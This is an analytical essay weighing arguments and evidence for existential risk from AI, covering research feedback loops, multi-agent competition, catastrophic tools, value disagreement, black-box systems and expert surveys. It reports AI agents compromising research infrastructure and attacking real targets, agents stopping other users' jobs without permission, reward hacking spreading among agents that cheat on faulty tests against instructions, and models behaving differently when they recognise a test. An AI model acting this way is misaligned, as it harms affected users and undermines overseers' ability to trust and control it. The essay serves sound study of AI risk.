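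The most dramatic possibility is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Grace replies that such a loop need not be fast, and gives the example that technology already helps to improve technology without causing an explosion. She also considers the argument that small differences between human and ape brains produced a huge difference in ability, so small improvements to AI might do the same. She answers that those differences may have mattered because they helped humans to communicate, and that AI researchers may not find an equally powerful improvement at the same stage.

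One reason a loop might be slow is that AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project would then take 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so research would be about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, research would be only five times faster.

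OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the company's research organization. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human researchers' working time. OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

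However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its measurements, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks, and computing power may too. OpenAI's November figures also varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

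In Grace's sketch of a slow feedback loop, AI contributes to AI research about as much as earlier technologies contributed to their own improvement. Agents that do three times as many workdays as the humans around them already seem to contribute more than that. But workdays measure effort, so these figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

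That July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible "critical" hacking abilities. The computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the fall. Slowing the work as a whole was harder, but people were still able to stop a particular model, which is evidence against the claim that events already move too fast for them.

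### Competition that nobody wants

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* covers situations where each party responds sensibly to the others but the result is bad for all of them. For example, a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. According to the argument, advanced AI could create such situations or make existing ones worse, to the point where they threaten humanity.

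AI Impacts gives the example of a company choosing between pesticides. If the company chose a less dangerous but more expensive one, customers would buy from a competitor that used the cheap one, so the company would lose business and nobody would be better off. AI could help companies find pesticides that work better, but also pesticides whose harms are harder to trace to the companies, and competition might force every company to use these pesticides. Hidden harms would be especially serious because courts and regulators can only act against a company if they can connect it to the damage.

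The weakest step is the one from harm to existential harm. Grace and her co-authors write that they "do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad". They add that AI could also improve matters. An arms race needs some uncertainty about who will win, so better information about who is ahead could make racing less attractive.

Small-scale experiments on groups of AI agents offer some evidence about the mechanism. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues gave agents a shared resource that couldn't satisfy every user, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models.

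The teams did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

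These results are evidence against Grace's guess that AI systems coordinate better than people, although Paliskara and colleagues didn't test human teams. They are only weak evidence of destructive competition, because many of the failures came from poor organization. In the clinic, extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that aren't competing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

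Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Even so, the results are a reason to test agents in groups, because a model that follows the rules when alone may break them after seeing others do so.

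Paliskara and colleagues point out that remedies such as a team lead may not be available when groups of agents form on their own. The same is true of the rivalries that matter most for existential risk. A government can make every pesticide company follow the same rules, but there is no comparable authority over states racing to build advanced AI.

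## Arguments from dangerous tools, human disagreement and general signs of risk

AI could also make it easier for people to cause a catastrophe themselves. AI Impacts has two arguments of this kind, one about dangerous technologies and one about conflicting human values. Its arguments from large impacts, black boxes and expert opinion give more general reasons to expect trouble, without describing how it would happen.

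### Tools that make other dangers worse

The argument from catastrophic tools starts from the premise that some non-AI technologies would threaten humanity if anyone developed them. According to AI Impacts, AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies and widen access to them, and therefore poses an existential risk. In an engineered pandemic, for example, the virus would kill people, but AI would have enabled more people to make it, and sooner.

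The argument has four versions. In one, AI speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies. AI Impacts names molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as dangers people can already foresee, and expects that there are others. The physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. A surge of AI research might uncover several such technologies in quick succession. Facing them sooner would be worse, presumably because laws and defences would have less time to develop.

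Another version concerns a "vulnerable world", where a technology gives small groups great destructive power without giving anyone a matching defence. Few people want to destroy humanity or would risk doing so for some other aim, so the danger depends heavily on how many people have the means. If each person with the means independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 1% with 1,000 such people and about 63% with 100,000.

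AI could also make unpopular projects easier, because a few people could carry out a large and terrible project without many helpers who might refuse or try to stop it. The risk depends partly on whether AI systems refuse such work, and on whether users can stop them from refusing. The last version of the argument is that as powerful technologies become more common, so do opportunities for a catastrophic accident, even if no one intends harm.

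AI Impacts replies to the discovery version that AI should also speed up the work of reducing risks. This reply is most convincing where defence consists mainly of thinking. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can also write the fix, and the developer can send it to users within days. A vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before it reaches billions of people, and AI can shorten those steps much less. Attackers face physical limits too, since someone who learns from an AI how to make a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and skill. The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between technologies, but the argument holds if attackers stay far enough ahead in even one of them.

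AI Impacts also objects that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. Several states have nuclear weapons, for example, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. However, those states are few and fear retaliation. A small group that wanted everyone dead would have much less reason to fear it, and an accident could happen without anyone deciding to use a weapon.

Another objection is that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts list thought it very easy to dismiss the idea that AI won't have applications in bioweapons, since AI can already make predictions about proteins. This doesn't answer the objection, because a weapon could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. Most evidence about misuse concerns harm on a smaller scale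 than extinction.

In his statement on the AI Impacts page, Bengio reported no strong evidence that the AI of 2024 helped with biological weapons, but warned that researchers had hardly assessed future large-scale threats. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against biological misuse to new models as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. Neither company had definite evidence of such help.

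The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Agents attacked real targets in AISI's July 2026 tests, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. A cyberattack seems much less likely than a plague to cause extinction by itself, though it could help someone steal dangerous research or disable systems people need in an emergency. Overall, the evidence supports the premise that AI widens access to harmful technology much better than it supports the conclusion that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

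### People who would want different futures

Even someone who isn't a terrorist could do something terrible with enough power. AI Impacts gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree about policy today. Given arbitrary power, the utilitarian might replace the world with efficient machines for producing pleasure, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might fill it with magnificent churches. Each might consider the other two futures a radical loss.

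AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* argues that people who broadly agree about good outcomes now may, if they had much more power, want outcomes that others would consider catastrophic. AI may give some people or groups that power, so the page concludes that the result may be catastrophic by the standards of most other people.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, explains that the disagreement could stay hidden because people developed all moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor. The systems agree about those cases but diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian who have similar habits of thought and read the same blogs. With unlimited power, one would fill the universe with bliss, while the other, who cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer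 it empty.

This resembles Jenner and Treutlein's worry about an AI whose values are almost perfect in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere. It also complicates Grace's point that an AI with values inside the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. If some values in that range would lead to futures that most people would find appalling, her comparison is less reassuring, but human control is also a less attractive alternative to AI control.

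The argument works best for people with unlimited ambitions. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that many people don't want their preferences carried out everywhere and could be satisfied with a small region of the universe. Suppose three groups can either share the universe equally or fight for all of it, each with a one-in-three chance of winning. A group that values twice the space twice as much would gain nothing on average by fighting, and would lose whatever the fight destroyed. A group that needs only a tenth of the space would get all it wanted by sharing. Another commenter suggested that people who care only about their own share could unite against anyone who tried to take everything.

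AI Impacts offers the counterargument that human values might be similar after enough reflection. This is hard to assess because nobody has observed such reflection. Someone with great power also might not wait for it. Its other counterargument is that the reasoning applies to anything that helps people get what they want, such as literacy, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

That objection succeeds against the argument as written, because no premise covers how AI would distribute power. Literacy gives almost everyone a little power, so people can still restrain one another, but AI might give a few people so much that nobody could restrain them. Adding that premise would distinguish AI from most other technologies, but the argument would then depend on the same concentration of power that critics of gradual disempowerment considered a more likely danger. Some of the outcomes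 also fall outside AI Impacts' definition of an existential risk. Replacing humans with pleasure machines would be extinction, but humans might still be in charge of a world full of unwanted churches.

### From large impacts to large risks

The argument from large impacts has two versions with different conclusions. In the version on the 2024 list, AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. On an older, longer page, AI Impacts argues that a development with large impacts is more likely to change humanity's long-term path, and that such developments are more worth influencing, other things being equal. Since AI also looks possible to influence, AI Impacts concludes that trying to do so is probably worthwhile.

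Something can be worth influencing without being dangerous. If a medicine will certainly save between one million and ten million lives, depending on how governments distribute it, then its distribution is well worth influencing, but it poses no risk of catastrophe. Conversely, an asteroid that nobody could deflect would be a risk that wasn't worth trying to influence. To get from the older conclusion to the newer one, someone has to show that AI could plausibly produce catastrophic outcomes, which the other arguments try to do.

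The list's rule of thumb is too weak to fill this gap. AI Impacts notes that electricity production also has enormous impacts compared with stopping it, but nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk. On its longer page, AI Impacts adds that the size of a "development" depends on how much people group together, so all of AI sounds much bigger than one change to an algorithm. The rule helps exclude trivial matters, such as spending half an hour choosing jam, but is much less useful for comparing AI with other large and vague causes.

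Ngo's weak version of the argument avoids some of this vagueness with the prediction that advanced AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution. The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that the argument also requires feasible ways to improve AI's long-term effects, which people may not have had for the industrial revolution. Ngo guesses that AI will arrive faster and concentrate power more, so its effects will be easier to influence. In other arguments, speed and concentration of power are reasons for fear.

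Recent forecasts support the premise about impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports where AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) placed AI on a ten-level scale of technological importance. In April and May 2026, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking by 2040 as a technology of the century (like electricity), a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture, and an 11% chance of ranking with the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

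But 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These respondents evidently didn't assume that a large impact would be bad, although someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster.

### Systems that nobody understands

Grace, Young and Hart (2024) claim in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* that humans have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works. AI developers instead start with a random system and change it repeatedly until it behaves as they want, so they don't know what mechanisms it ends up using. They argue that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

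Drug development is a counterexample to the opening claim, because it often proceeds by trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. People have also improved biological products for practical use without fully understanding them. But medicine is fairly safe because developers test drugs on small groups before giving them to millions of people, and AI Impacts uses a clinical trial to illustrate the need for caution. Trials of AI provide less assurance because an AI system, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested, and some recent models recognize that they might be in a test. This makes it more valuable to understand the mechanisms of AI systems.

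The objection about scale is more damaging, because even if a technology is riskier than usual when people understand it poorly, that doesn't show how large the risk is. A poorly understood recommendation system might fail in strange ways without threatening humanity. The argument has to be combined with another about what powerful AI systems could do.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, could weaken the premise about ignorance. A LessWrong commenter thought this research was going fairly well and called "black box" something of a mischaracterization. By 2026, researchers could identify many of the concepts that parts of a model represent, so the premise is less true than it was. But this knowledge doesn't yet let anyone reliably predict what a model will do over a long task. After the July 2026 incident, AISI's researchers learned about Mythos 5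 largely by replaying the attack under different conditions, rather than by inspecting the model's internals.

AI researchers expected limited progress in understanding why AI systems make the choices they do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. About 61% of respondents gave this less than a 40% chance.

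### What the experts' 5% is worth

The same survey is the main evidence for the argument from expert opinion. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone was also meant to answer a question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

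| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. The median for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for one caused by AI advances, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. Different randomly chosen respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers.

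AI Impacts gives a wider range of medians in its blog post, "0.4% to 5%". The lower figure probably comes from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues. In that study, 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, AI experts 3%, and general experts on existential risk 4.75%, according to the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' own survey, published in October 2025. These numbers are for literal extinction by 2100, whereas the 5% also covers severe disempowerment and has no deadline, so part of the gap may come from different questions rather than disagreement.

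AI Impacts objects that most expert groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and that none it knows of has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years away. The survey contains evidence for this objection. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but their date for automating every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI agents produced OpenAI's result on one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, within about three years.

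That error suggests that the researchers underestimated the speed of progress, but it doesn't show whether their 5% is too high or too low. Short-range forecasts have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate a year ahead. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but accurate one-year benchmark forecasts don't show that they can predict extinction.

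Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (October 2025), Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI didn't produce the result, but it also makes the result less impressive, because the median may not depend much on respondents' expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

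The 5% figure may also depend on how people think about small probabilities. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She is probably right, but the example still shows that the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight. The survey provides stronger evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, which refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI is concerned.

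Grace's team ran another survey in 2024, but its results weren't yet available when she wrote the FAQ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, so the higher mean isn't evidence that AI researchers have become more worried.

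### What readers found convincing

AI Impacts invited readers of its August 2024 post to vote on whether each argument was compelling. On LessWrong, one commenter was surprised that the argument from expert opinion was rated least compelling. Others replied that AI experts had a poor record on such questions, that their answers changed with the wording, and that people who know the subject should judge the reasons for themselves. The votes are hard to interpret because one reader of the blog took the question to be whether existential risk was likely, not just possible, and therefore often voted no.

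The argument from expert opinion also did worst in Grace and Young's informal poll of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. The arguments from human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed raised the estimates most. As a commenter pointed out, the median participant started at 11%, so learning that experts say 5% was a reason to go lower.

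The differences between arguments deserve little weight. In the main round, 65% of participants didn't change their estimate. Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. Counterarguments seemed to have more effect. In a small early round that included them, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged.

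Neither poll measured how remedies differ between the arguments, which one blog reader wanted the list to show. For catastrophic tools, the remedies include controls on dangerous materials and limits on what AI will help with. For human non-alignment, they include laws that stop anyone from gaining unchecked power, and for black boxes, better interpretability and slower release. The argument from expert opinion doesn't suggest a particular remedy. As one LessWrong commenter put it, knowing that experts are worried wouldn't help an alignment researcher decide what mathematics to work on.
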